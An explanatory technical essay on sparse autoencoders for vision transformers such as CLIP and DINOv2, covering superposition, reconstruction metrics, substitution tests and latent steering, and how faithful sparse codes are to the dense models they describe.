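# Dense and sparse vision models: what a sparse account keeps, loses and adds

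## What is made sparse, and what would count as a loss?

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers. The model's last layer, or separate software, uses these numbers to name the objects in the image, trace their outlines or estimate how far away they are. In nearly all current models the lists are dense, meaning that almost every number is nonzero for every image. Hardly any of these numbers has a meaning that a person could put into words. Researchers who want to know what a model has picked up from an image therefore look for a sparse version, in which most numbers are zero and the few others might each stand for something recognisable, such as a beak, a striped texture or the colour red.

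"Sparse" covers several different operations, and a sparse version can lose little in one sense but a great deal in another.

### From pixels to embeddings

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the design behind most models in this field. The model first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned matrix turns the raw colour values of each patch into a vector, the patch embedding, which has 768 numbers in the "Base" size of the model. The model adds to each patch embedding a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector at the front of the sequence, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

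All 197 vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, self-attention moves information between the vectors, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the class token contains information from the whole image. Its 768 numbers are the image embedding, from which a classifier predicts the label.

A sparse code can start from the image embedding or from the patch embeddings. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) recodes the class token of CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and of DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) recodes the patch embeddings instead, which shows where in an image an entry of the code is active.

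### Why single numbers are hard to read

An embedding often can't be read one number at a time, by finding the images that make each number large, because many units are polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines polysemantic units as those that respond to many different and unrelated features.

Part of the reason is the architecture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the vectors passing between a transformer's layers have no preferred axes. One could apply any invertible transformation to the whole space, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but whose individual numbers all mean something else. So there is no reason to expect number 412 of an embedding to stand for anything. The units inside the MLPs do have preferred axes, because a non-linear function acts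 on each unit separately, but many of them are polysemantic too.

To explain this, Elhage and colleagues developed the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap a little. They demonstrated this in very small networks trained on artificial data. One network was trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

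Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. This interference matters little if the features are rare, since two of them seldom occur together and the network's non-linear function can filter out small false readings. A space of several hundred dimensions has much more room. Only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular in a 768-dimensional space, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension.

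Superposition is a popular explanation, but it is uncertain how far it carries over to real vision models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Superposition would produce polysemantic units, but they can also have other causes. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues in which random initialisation alone leaves some neurons polysemantic, even when neurons outnumber features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the methods that extract sparse features can find interpretable ones even without superposition. An interpretable sparse code is therefore weak evidence that the dense model stored its features in superposition.

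### The linear representation hypothesis

Sparse recoding rests on a slightly broader assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, give it a formal statement. An activation $a$ with $d$ numbers satisfies the hypothesis if one can write it as

$$a = zD,$$

where $D$ is a dictionary of $c$ directions, each of length one, and $z$ lists how strongly each direction is present. There must be far more directions than dimensions ($c \gg d$). Any two directions must be nearly perpendicular, with a dot product of at most some small $\varepsilon$. And $z$ may have no more than $k$ non-zero entries, with $k$ much smaller than $c$.

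Some direct evidence for this comes from images. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) ran pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together through a vision transformer. The sum of the first two embeddings was close to the embedding of the combined picture. The same was true for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two animals together. Over ten such examples, the match was clearly better than chance in the embeddings and no better than chance in the raw pixels. Ten examples are few, and whole objects side by side are probably the easiest case.

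Klindt and colleagues mention a harder case, which they regard as open. If a model only added up its concepts, it would give "a blue triangle and a red square" the same vector as "a blue square and a red triangle". A model that can tell these images apart must do more than add up concepts.

Fel and colleagues start from the hypothesis but also end up doubting that it is complete. The directions they extracted from DINOv2 are less perpendicular than the definition requires, and part of the representation looks dense rather than sparse. They suggest that concepts may be regions around typical examples (a rabbit among animals, brown among colours) rather than unbounded directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026)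 concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in what counts as the same representation. The practical risk for a sparse code is that a method that can only find directions will break up or miss any concept that is not a direction.

The three formal conditions also don't require that people understand the decomposition. Chiaburu and colleagues note this and call the conditions necessary at most, because a decomposition can satisfy all three and still consist of directions that nobody can name.

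### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding the dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the stored activations of a finished model. It has two halves. In the notation of Klotz and colleagues, the encoder turns an embedding $x$ into a code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the embedding:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b.$$

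The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ and takes the dot product of what remains with one learned pattern per entry of the code. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The decoder multiplies every active latent by its own direction, adds these up and restores the offset. The rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are thus the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimise

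$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

a reconstruction term plus a sparsity term $S$, whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher chooses. No label and no human judgement enters this objective.

SAEs differ mainly in how they force activations to zero. The original version uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK only requires an average of $K$ across a batch, so a crowded image can use more latents than a plain one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes activations below it and directly penalises the number of active latents. Matryoshka SAEs combine one of these rules with nested dictionaries, in which a small first group of latents must reconstruct the embedding as well as it can before larger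 groups refine the result.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains that the L1 penalty also shrinks the activations that remain nonzero, so the code understates how strongly a feature is present. TopK avoids this and lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly, but that number is the same for an image of a blank wall as for one of a street market.

A TopK SAE with 4,096 latents that keeps 32 of them can recode the 768 numbers of a Base-size image embedding. Klotz and colleagues used these two settings for their largest dictionaries, choosing 32 because a photograph in their bird dataset has about that many annotated attributes on average. The new vector has 4,096 entries, more than five times as many as the old one, but 4,064 of them are zero. The image is described by which 32 latents are active and how strongly. There are about $10^{80}$ ways to pick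 32 latents out of 4,096, so the code can still distinguish an enormous number of images.

"Compression" here therefore means fewer active latents per image, not a shorter vector. Under the superposition hypothesis, the dense embedding is already compressed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes polysemantic models as compressed versions of larger imaginary networks in which every neuron has one meaning, and the SAE is an attempt to unpack them. Fel and colleagues went further than the example above by recoding each 768-number DINOv2 vector with 32,000 latents, only eight of which were active at a time.

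A result from compressed sensing, cited by Klindt and colleagues, suggests that unpacking is possible. One can recover $N$ possible features, of which at most $K$ are active, from a vector longer than roughly $K \log(N/K)$. For 4,096 features and 32 active ones, this is about 155, up to a constant factor, which is well below 768. But the guarantee assumes that one already knows the directions and searches properly for the best code for each input. An SAE has to learn the directions, and it finds each code in a single pass, with one matrix multiplication and one non-linear step. Klindt and colleagues report a proof that an encoder this simple cannot recover the codes optimally. So a feature that is missing from an SAE may well be present in the dense model.

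### What the standard measurements capture

Two numbers accompany almost every SAE. L0 is the average number of active latents per input; in the example it is 32. Explained variance, or R², measures the reconstruction:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average embedding. A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than giving the average every time. The DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues reached an R² above 88% with its eight active latents, which leaves up to 12% of the variance outside the sparse account.

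R² means little without L0 beside it. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of SAE with 12,288 latents each, and all of them reconstructed well. However, about half the latents (roughly 6,100) were active at once in the ReLU type, and a fifth (roughly 2,450) in the TopK type. A high R² is unimpressive in these two types because the embeddings they reconstructed had only 384 or 768 numbers. The third type, which picks latents one after another by matching pursuit, used about 100 and still reached R² values between 0.89 and 0.99.

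Linear probes instead measure whether a given concept is available in the embedding. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers to separate, say, birds with striped breasts from all other birds. If it succeeds on images it was not trained on, the embedding contains the information in an easily accessible form, but this does not show that the model uses it. Probes serve as a ceiling for judging sparse codes. Klotz and colleagues trained one probe per attribute on the dense embeddings and compared the latents of their SAEs with the result.

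### Recoding, retraining and pruning

An SAE leaves the dense model's weights unchanged. Its sparse code is a description of what the model computes, so we can ask whether that description is faithful, meaning whether it matches the model's actual computation.

Another approach is to train a model that produces sparse representations from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* classes this as interpretability by design, as opposed to analysing a conventional model after training. Sparse CLIP, a variant of CLIP with sparsity built into its training, is an example. Such a model has no reconstruction error because it has no earlier vector to reconstruct. Sparse CLIP's features may resemble those of an ordinary CLIP, but showing this would require comparing the two models.

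Researchers prune a trained network by setting many of its weights to zero, and they usually train the rest a little longer to recover accuracy. This makes the weights sparse, but not necessarily the representation. A unit that keeps 50 of its 500 incoming connections still adds up 50 products, and the total will rarely be exactly zero. A heavily pruned network can therefore have embeddings as dense as before, and whether people understand it any better has to be tested.

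Only recoding is meant to explain an unchanged dense model. Retraining and pruning each produce a new model, which may be useful and easier to study. Findings about the new model apply to the original only to the extent that the two work in the same way. Equal accuracy does not establish this, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

### Four things that can go missing

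The most literal loss is of *signal*, the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. *Behaviour* is lost if the dense model's output changes when its later layers receive $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$. *Concepts* are lost if a property that a probe could read from the dense embedding can no longer be read from the sparse code, or if no latent or small group of latents represents it. *Readability* fails when people cannot work out what the latents mean. Strictly, this is a failure to gain something, since the dense numbers were already unreadable. The signal comparison does not apply to a retrained or pruned model, but the other three do, with the original dense model as the standard.

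A code can easily score perfectly on some of these and fail on others. One that copies the embedding loses no signal, behaviour or concepts, but it is no more readable than the original. If the code is just the word "bird", it is perfectly readable but has lost almost everything else. Real SAEs fall between these extremes, where failures are harder to spot.

A reconstruction can preserve nearly all of the signal and still change the model's behaviour. R² weights each direction by how much the embeddings vary along it, while a classifier weights directions by how useful they are. Suppose that a direction with 1% of the variance carries the difference between two species of gull. An SAE that drops this direction and reconstructs everything else perfectly has an R² of 0.99, but the classifier can no longer tell the gulls apart. For a linear classifier with weights $W$, the change in the output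 is exactly $(x - \hat{x})W^{\top}$, so the effect depends on the error's direction as well as its size. Accordingly, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports explained variance and, separately, the fraction of the damage from deleting an activation that is avoided by substituting its reconstruction.

The same formula limits a common way of finding out which latents matter. Fel and colleagues replace the activations in a classifier with $ZD$, the codes times the dictionary, to calculate how much each latent contributes to each class. These contributions are exact for the reconstruction, but for DINOv2 itself they omit whatever the classifier uses from the variance that the reconstruction misses, which is up to 12% of the total.

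Unchanged behaviour does not guarantee that the concepts have been kept either, because behaviour is measured only on particular tasks. Fel and colleagues found that classifying objects, outlining them and estimating depth use largely different sets of latents. A sparse code could therefore keep every object label correct but lose the shading and perspective cues needed to estimate depth, and a test on labels alone would not detect the loss.

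A concept can also remain in the reconstruction without having a latent of its own. Klotz and colleagues searched for the latents that best matched each annotated attribute, using up to three per attribute. On the bird photographs, every type of SAE scored well below the probes on the dense embeddings. Some of that gap is probably due to concepts being scattered across latents rather than lost, because the probes could weigh all the numbers in the embedding, while the matched latents counted only as on or off. The comparison also covers only the annotated attributes, so other concepts could be lost without affecting the scores.

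To test readability, Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent from captions of image patches and the latent's activity on each patch. The language model then used that explanation to predict the latent's activity on patches of other images from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. R² was at least 0.89 in all 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, but the average score was below 0.5 in every one. This included the matching-pursuit SAEs, which had only about 100 active latents, so insufficient sparsity does not explain their low scores. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation of the test, which is that captions discard visual detail and the language model makes mistakes, so a low score does not always mean that a latent is obscure. They also compared the usual quality measures with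 each other across these combinations. Only three pairs correlated strongly, two of them in the opposite direction from what one would expect under the linear representation hypothesis.

A latent can be easy to interpret without being the right match for a concept. Klotz and colleagues matched one latent to the concept "sports ball", but the four images it responded to most strongly all relate to tennis, and one shows no ball. Anyone looking at those images would readily label the latent "tennis" instead.

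## Does the dense model behave the same when it runs on the sparse code?

The training objective of an SAE compares an activation with its reconstruction, but doesn't measure how the reconstruction affects the rest of the vision model's computation. To test this, researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model and compare the output with the usual one.

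### The substitution test, step by step

Choose a layer of the dense model and write $g$ for everything that comes after it, up to the final output. For each test image, the substitution test then goes like this:

1. Run the dense model on the image up to the chosen layer and record the activation $x$.
2. Encode $x$ into the sparse code $z$.
3. Decode $z$ into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
4. Put $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$ and run the remaining layers, with their weights unchanged, to get $g(\hat{x})$.
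5. Compare $g(\hat{x})$ with $g(x)$, the model's ordinary output.

Only the activation differs between the two runs, so any difference in output comes from the reconstruction error.

With CLIP, the output is usually a zero-shot classification, in which CLIP assigns an image to one of a list of classes without any training on that list. CLIP's second network turns a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", into a vector with the same number of dimensions as the image embedding. The predicted class is the one whose phrase vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. A substitution test changes only the image embedding and leaves the phrase vectors as they are.

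How hard the test is depends on the SAE's layer and on which vectors the researcher replaces. At the last layer, the reconstruction goes through little more than a matrix multiplication before it is compared with the phrases. At layer 4 of 12, eight more layers process the reconstruction error and can shrink or amplify it. If only the class token goes through the SAE at layer 4, the patch vectors stay intact, and self-attention in the later layers can copy from them much of what the class token has lost. A good result at an early layer may then have little to do with the SAE.

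Researchers can compare the outputs in several ways. Agreement is the share of images for which both runs give the same class. The KL divergence compares the complete lists of class probabilities, $p$ from the dense model and $\hat{p}$ from the run on the reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{\hat{p}_c}.$$

KL divergence is zero only if the two lists of probabilities are identical. Agreement and KL divergence measure how closely the output matches the dense model's, including its mistakes, while accuracy and cross-entropy loss measure how well it matches human labels. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and the loss falls as the model puts more probability on the correct answer. If a sparse code is faithful to a model with 69% accuracy, it should also reproduce the model's errors on the other 31% of images, and accuracy alone can't show whether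 it does.

### Hundreds of active latents per patch

In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released an open toolkit for studying vision transformers, and SAEs for every layer of a CLIP model and of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They trained the SAEs on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. Each SAE has 49,152 latents for an activation of 768 numbers.

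The codes were much less sparse than those of language models. Good SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a language model of similar width, have 12 to 74 active latents per token (a word or a fragment of one). The SAEs for CLIP needed about 500 or more per patch to explain a comparable share of the variance. A TopK rule brought the number down to 64 or 128, but the latents were still partly polysemantic. Joseph and colleagues also examined an SAE that another researcher had trained for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator. It had 122,631 active latents per class token, yet people had used it successfully to steer the generated images.

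Joseph and colleagues offer four possible explanations. Images may simply contain more information per token than text. Each CLIP patch also covers a larger share of the input, because this model (ViT-B/32, with patches of 32 by 32 pixels) has about 50 tokens per image, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. With 500 active latents per token, an image has about 25,000 in total, which is similar to the roughly 12,000 to 76,000 for a text of 1,024 tokens with 12 to 74 each. The class token may need many latents because it summarises the whole image. Finally, the training methods come from language models and may not suit images well. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that patches near the centre of the image activate more latents than patches at the edge. That fits the first explanation, since photographers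 tend to put their subject in the middle, but it doesn't rule out the others.

High L0 values make it easier to pass the substitution test. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Prisma SAE for CLIP's class token at layer 11 had an average of 916 active latents per ImageNet image, more than the 768 numbers in the activation they reconstruct.

Reconstruction quality depends on the method used to find the sparse code as well as the number of latents. In *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding*, Valentin, Sindhwan and colleagues (2025) recoded CLIP embeddings with a version of K-SVD, an older algorithm that alternates between searching for good codes and improving the dictionary. It recovered about two thirds of the original signal, while their SAE baseline recovered about one sixth. One sixth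 is very low for an SAE on CLIP, so a weak baseline may account for part of the gap. Still, an activation may have a good sparse code even if a particular method reconstructs it poorly.

### A small drop in accuracy

Qin and colleagues ran the substitution test on the same Prisma SAE, as a comparison for their own model, which is sparse from the start. They let CLIP classify images from the reconstructed vectors and measured zero-shot accuracy:

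| Test set | Dense CLIP, % | On the SAE reconstruction, % |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| Average of ImageNet and five related sets | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| Average of six fine-grained sets | 71.1 | 69.5 |
| Flower species | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| Aircraft models | 24.6 | 22.9 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 89.6 | 89.1 |

The baseline in this comparison is a model that Qin and colleagues label "OpenAI ViT-B/32". Their own sparse models have a larger baseline, a ViT-L/14 that reaches 78.0% on ImageNet. The SAE therefore accounts for the drop from 68.8% to 67.5%, while the gap between 67.5% and 78.0% mostly reflects the difference in model size.

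The dense model loses little accuracy when it runs on the SAE's sparse code. Joseph and colleagues trained the SAE only on ImageNet, but accuracy also holds up on different kinds of images, including sketches and scenes. However, accuracy on flower species fell by 3.8 points, nearly three times the drop on ImageNet, while accuracy on cat and dog breeds hardly changed. The SAE may keep the broad outline of an image and drop some of the small differences between similar classes. That would explain the loss on flowers, but it doesn't fit the result on breeds very well.

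These figures are compatible with very different levels of agreement between the two models. Out of 1,000 ImageNet images, the dense model gets 688 right and the substituted model 675. If the substituted model changed only 13 of the dense model's answers, all from right to wrong, the two would agree on 987 images. But the substituted model could also be right on all 312 images that the dense model gets wrong, and wrong on 325 that the dense model gets right. The two would then agree on only 363 images, with the same accuracies. Given how well the SAE reconstructs, the true figure is surely much closer to 987, but only a direct count could establish it.

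### Agreement and loss in language models

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, made this direct comparison for language models, which predict the next token. They inserted SAE reconstructions at eight layers of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, keeping only the 64 largest latents each time. At layer 30, the loss rose from 5.29 to 6.21 bits, and the most probable next token stayed the same in 67.0% of cases. This agreement was 36.2% at layer 20 and 0.8% at layer 4. The results at early layers may be worse than they should be, because they applied the same TopK rule to every SAE, even those trained with a different rule.

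They also followed the error from layer to layer. Errors that entered at an early layer grew quickly over the next one or two layers, while errors that entered near the end stayed about the same size. The late layers had two advantages, a shorter path to the output and better reconstructions to begin with. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers. It would take a separate test to find out whether CLIP or DINOv2 behaves more like Llama or GPT-2 here.

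The main aim of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal was a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about the dense model that one derives by way of the sparse code. It starts from the inequality

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta.$$

Here $R(M)$ is the dense model's expected loss on new text. $R(h_G)$ is its loss when it runs on reconstructions that use only a fixed pool $G$ of latents, those that appeared in an earlier calibration sample. $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the dense model and the model on unrestricted reconstructions. The last term covers new text that needs a latent outside the pool, where $\eta$ is the probability of such text and $\Delta$ is the largest difference in loss that it could cause. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate each term on fresh text and add a margin for sampling error.

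They count a certificate as informative if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing all tokens with equal probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The SAE at layer 20 meets this low standard, given a large enough sample, even though the substituted model and the dense model agree on little more than a third of the tokens. An informative certificate therefore guarantees that the reconstructions retain a fair amount of predictive information, but not that the model behaves the same.

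### When the reconstruction lowers the loss

In the Prisma experiments, Joseph and colleagues found that replacing a vision model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction reduced the cross-entropy loss at some layers. The reduction was clearest for CLIP's class token with a TopK SAE that kept 64 latents, where it grew towards the later layers. It also occurred at some layers of DINO. The SAEs for CLIP's patches showed no significant improvement.

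Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise, though they say the precise mechanism is still unclear. With only 64 latents to describe an image, the SAE has to rely on patterns that are common across many images, and it drops details peculiar to one. If those details tend to mislead the classifier, removing them improves classification.

If the loss falls when the dense model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, the model's behavior has still changed. Suppose the dense model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, and the same model on the reconstruction gives it 0.8. The loss falls from $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ to $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. An explanation of the dense model has to account for the 0.6, so this change counts against the SAE, just as a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 would, which would raise the loss by the same amount.

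The practical harm is greatest when researchers want to understand an error. CLIP can misclassify an object when someone writes a misleading word on it. If an SAE has no latent for writing, its reconstruction leaves the word out, so CLIP classifies the object correctly and its loss falls. Researchers who search the sparse code for the cause of the original mistake won't find it, because the SAE dropped it.

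Such changes can cancel out in an average. If the loss rises by 0.2 on half the images and falls by 0.2 on the other half, the average change is zero. The term $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ in the certificate therefore uses the absolute difference for each input, so improvements also count as deviations.

Researchers can also raise accuracy on purpose. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a procedure that encodes CLIP's class token with a TopK SAE and uses the active latents to modify the token before classification. On the large ViT-L/14 model, this improved accuracy on all three test datasets. The result confirms that a sparse code can improve accuracy because it changes the model's behavior.

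### Equal error and equal sparsity, different losses

Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error and the same L0 can preserve different information. For example, suppose the dense activation is $(3, 1)$, a classifier outputs "striped" if the second number exceeds 0.5, and each SAE can use only one latent.

- The first SAE's latent has the direction $(1, 0)$. The best reconstruction along it is $(3, 0)$, with a squared error of $0^2 + 1^2 = 1$.
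- The second SAE's latent has the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. The best strength is $3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 3$, which gives $(2.4, 1.8)$. The squared error is $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$.

The two reconstructions have equal error and sparsity, but only the second still leads to the output "striped". But the second SAE isn't better in general. Another classifier, which outputs "large" if the first number exceeds 2.5, is right on the first reconstruction, $(3, 0)$, and wrong on the second, $(2.4, 1.8)$. Someone who knows only the error and the L0 can't tell which of the two classifiers will fail.

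Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a general result of this kind for linear probes. Let the matrix $X$ contain the activations for $n$ inputs, one per row, and let $y$ list the correct answers to some question about these inputs. The best linear probe uses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - x_i \cdot w)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

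where $x_i$ is the activation for input $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Call the list of its predictions $q$. Deshpande fits a second probe to the reconstruction $\hat{X}$, which gives predictions $\hat{q}$, and measures the damage to the question as $\lVert q - \hat{q} \rVert^2$, the squared difference between the two lists. For every $\lambda > 0$, there is a set of activations with two reconstructions that use the same dictionary, have one active latent per input and have the same squared error. Even the damage averaged over all possible questions is the same. Yet each reconstruction does less damage than the other to some particular question. In Deshpande's illustration, with $\lambda = 0.5$, both have a squared error of 0.25. One causes damage of 0.037 to the first of two questions and none to the second, and for the other reconstruction it is the reverse.

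The proof establishes only that such cases exist. To see whether the freedom matters in practice, Deshpande trained SAEs with an extra term in the usual objective, the average damage to probes, and compared them with ordinary SAEs. All the trained models in these experiments are language models. For SAEs at block 8 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and about 32 of them active, the new objective reduced the damage by 10.6 to 11.4% in three pairs of runs, at practically the same reconstruction error. Results were clearly better on 67 to 69% of a large sample of random questions and clearly worse on 9 to 10%.

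These probes are retrained on each reconstruction, but the layers of the dense model have fixed weights, so Deshpande also ran a substitution test on GPT-2. The result depended on the task. On ordinary text, the new SAEs kept the output distribution slightly closer to the original than the ordinary SAEs did. When the model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs. In another language model, Pythia-160M, labelled concepts were very slightly harder to read from a handful of latents with the new SAEs. So an SAE can improve on what probes can recover and on average behaviour, and still get worse at a specific task and at isolating concepts. There is no reason to expect vision models to be exempt, since the algebra doesn't depend on the kind of input, but the size of these effects on images is unknown.

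### How a few very large activations hide error

A high R² can also be misleading because of extreme values. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector are enormous for certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these massive activations can place up to 99.9% of all the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Let $w$ be the share of the variance along PC1. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is simply $1 - R^2$, then splits into two parts:

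$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs copy the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first part is close to zero. The error on everything else is then about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported total. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs of Delisle and Tan explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside PC1.

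They repeated the measurement on a vision transformer, DINOv2 Base, and found the same pattern in a milder form. PC1 accounted for 96.2% of the variance of the patch activations after layer 8. An SAE with 6,144 latents, 32 of them active on average, had a total FVU of 0.013, or an R² of 98.7%. Outside PC1, the FVU was 0.343, so the SAE missed about a third of the remaining variance.

Vision transformers produce these outliers mostly in background patches, which they reuse to store intermediate results. Some versions of DINOv2 have registers, extra tokens that can hold these results instead. With registers, PC1 accounted for only 4.0% of the variance, and the total error (0.428) was close to the error outside PC1 (0.441). R², the usual measure, fell from 98.7% without registers to 57.2% with them, although the error outside PC1 increased much less. Comparing the R² of SAEs across models with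 and without registers is therefore close to meaningless.

In their vision experiment, Delisle and Tan measured reconstruction but did not run a substitution test. The experiment was small, covering a single layer with 512 training and 128 test images of low resolution. In language models, they found that the hidden error affects behaviour. When they let PC1 bypass the SAE, so that the latents only had to describe the rest, substitution did up to 44% less harm to the affected models. On DINOv2, the same change reduced the error outside PC1 only from 0.343 to 0.333, so any gain in behaviour would probably be modest too.

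### Editing one latent and watching the output

Substitution tests the whole code at once, so it can't show that a particular latent does what its label describes. Two dictionaries that produce identical reconstructions get the same result, even if one uses readable latents and the other uses meaningless ones. To test a single latent, researchers change its value and observe what the dense model does.

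Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a procedure that takes the reconstruction error out of the comparison. They encode the activation $x$, compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$, change one latent, decode the edited code and add $e$ back. Because the decoder is linear, the result is

$$x' = x + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j,$$

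where $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, and $z_j$ and $z_j'$ are its old and new values. Without an edit, $x'$ equals $x$ exactly, and the model behaves as usual. Any change in output is thus the effect of moving the dense model's own activation along one direction.

In one example from Stevens and colleagues, CLIP and a classifier for bird species identified a blue jay. The researchers selected the bird's wing, where the SAE's most active latent was one that responds to blue feathers in other photographs. When they reduced this latent, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In another example, DINOv2 and a linear classifier labeled each part of a beach scene. When the researchers suppressed a "sand" latent in every patch, the labels for the sand changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while those for the other regions hardly changed.

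These examples provide evidence that the direction behind a latent influences the output in the way its label predicts, which no substitution result can provide. However, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. Stevens and colleagues found their latents by manual exploration in an interactive tool, and they judged side effects largely by looking at the images. It is not known how often a plausible label would fail the same test.

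Joseph and colleagues tested steering in CLIP more systematically. They set a latent to a high value in all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is based on the squared changes in probability. A latent that moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words scores about $1/n$, so a high score means that the effect is concentrated on few words. With a threshold of 0.10 (about ten words), 1,322 of 12,000 latents at layer 11 counted as steerable. Roughly 100 of them pushed all the probability onto one word. For example, one latent moved almost all of it to "dragon".

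The remaining 89% are harder to judge. Joseph and colleagues note that these latents may have no meaningful effect on the output, may work only together with others, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for. The high setting may also push the activation so far outside its normal range that the model no longer responds sensibly. This limits the positive results too, because an effect at an extreme value shows what the direction can do, not how much it contributes on an ordinary image. The score also doesn't measure coherence, so a latent that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would still score well.

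Individual neurons of the dense model were steerable about as often as SAE latents, at 10 to 15% in the deeper layers. But the SAE has far more latents than the model has neurons, so the latents covered more concepts. A sample of a quarter of the latents covered about 550 vocabulary words, while a quarter of the neurons covered about 50.

Setting a latent to zero is a gentler edit, because zero is its normal value for most images. Joseph and colleagues used it to remove unwanted cues. Suppressing latents for blond hair helped CLIP classify gender in portraits where blond hair and gender are correlated. Suppressing latents for land or water backgrounds helped it classify birds, and suppressing latents for writing protected it from misleading words. The edits worked best in the middle layers. Since they improved the intended classification, these latents must carry at least part of the unwanted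 cue.

An edit can't reveal what the SAE has missed, though, because the procedure of Stevens and colleagues adds the SAE's error back. In the example with the activation $(3, 1)$, the SAE with the direction $(1, 0)$ leaves an error of $(0, 1)$. Setting its latent to zero and adding the error back gives $(0, 1)$, and the classifier still outputs "striped". No edit to this latent will affect the stripes. The latent would look specific, and only the substitution test would show that the code omits the stripes.

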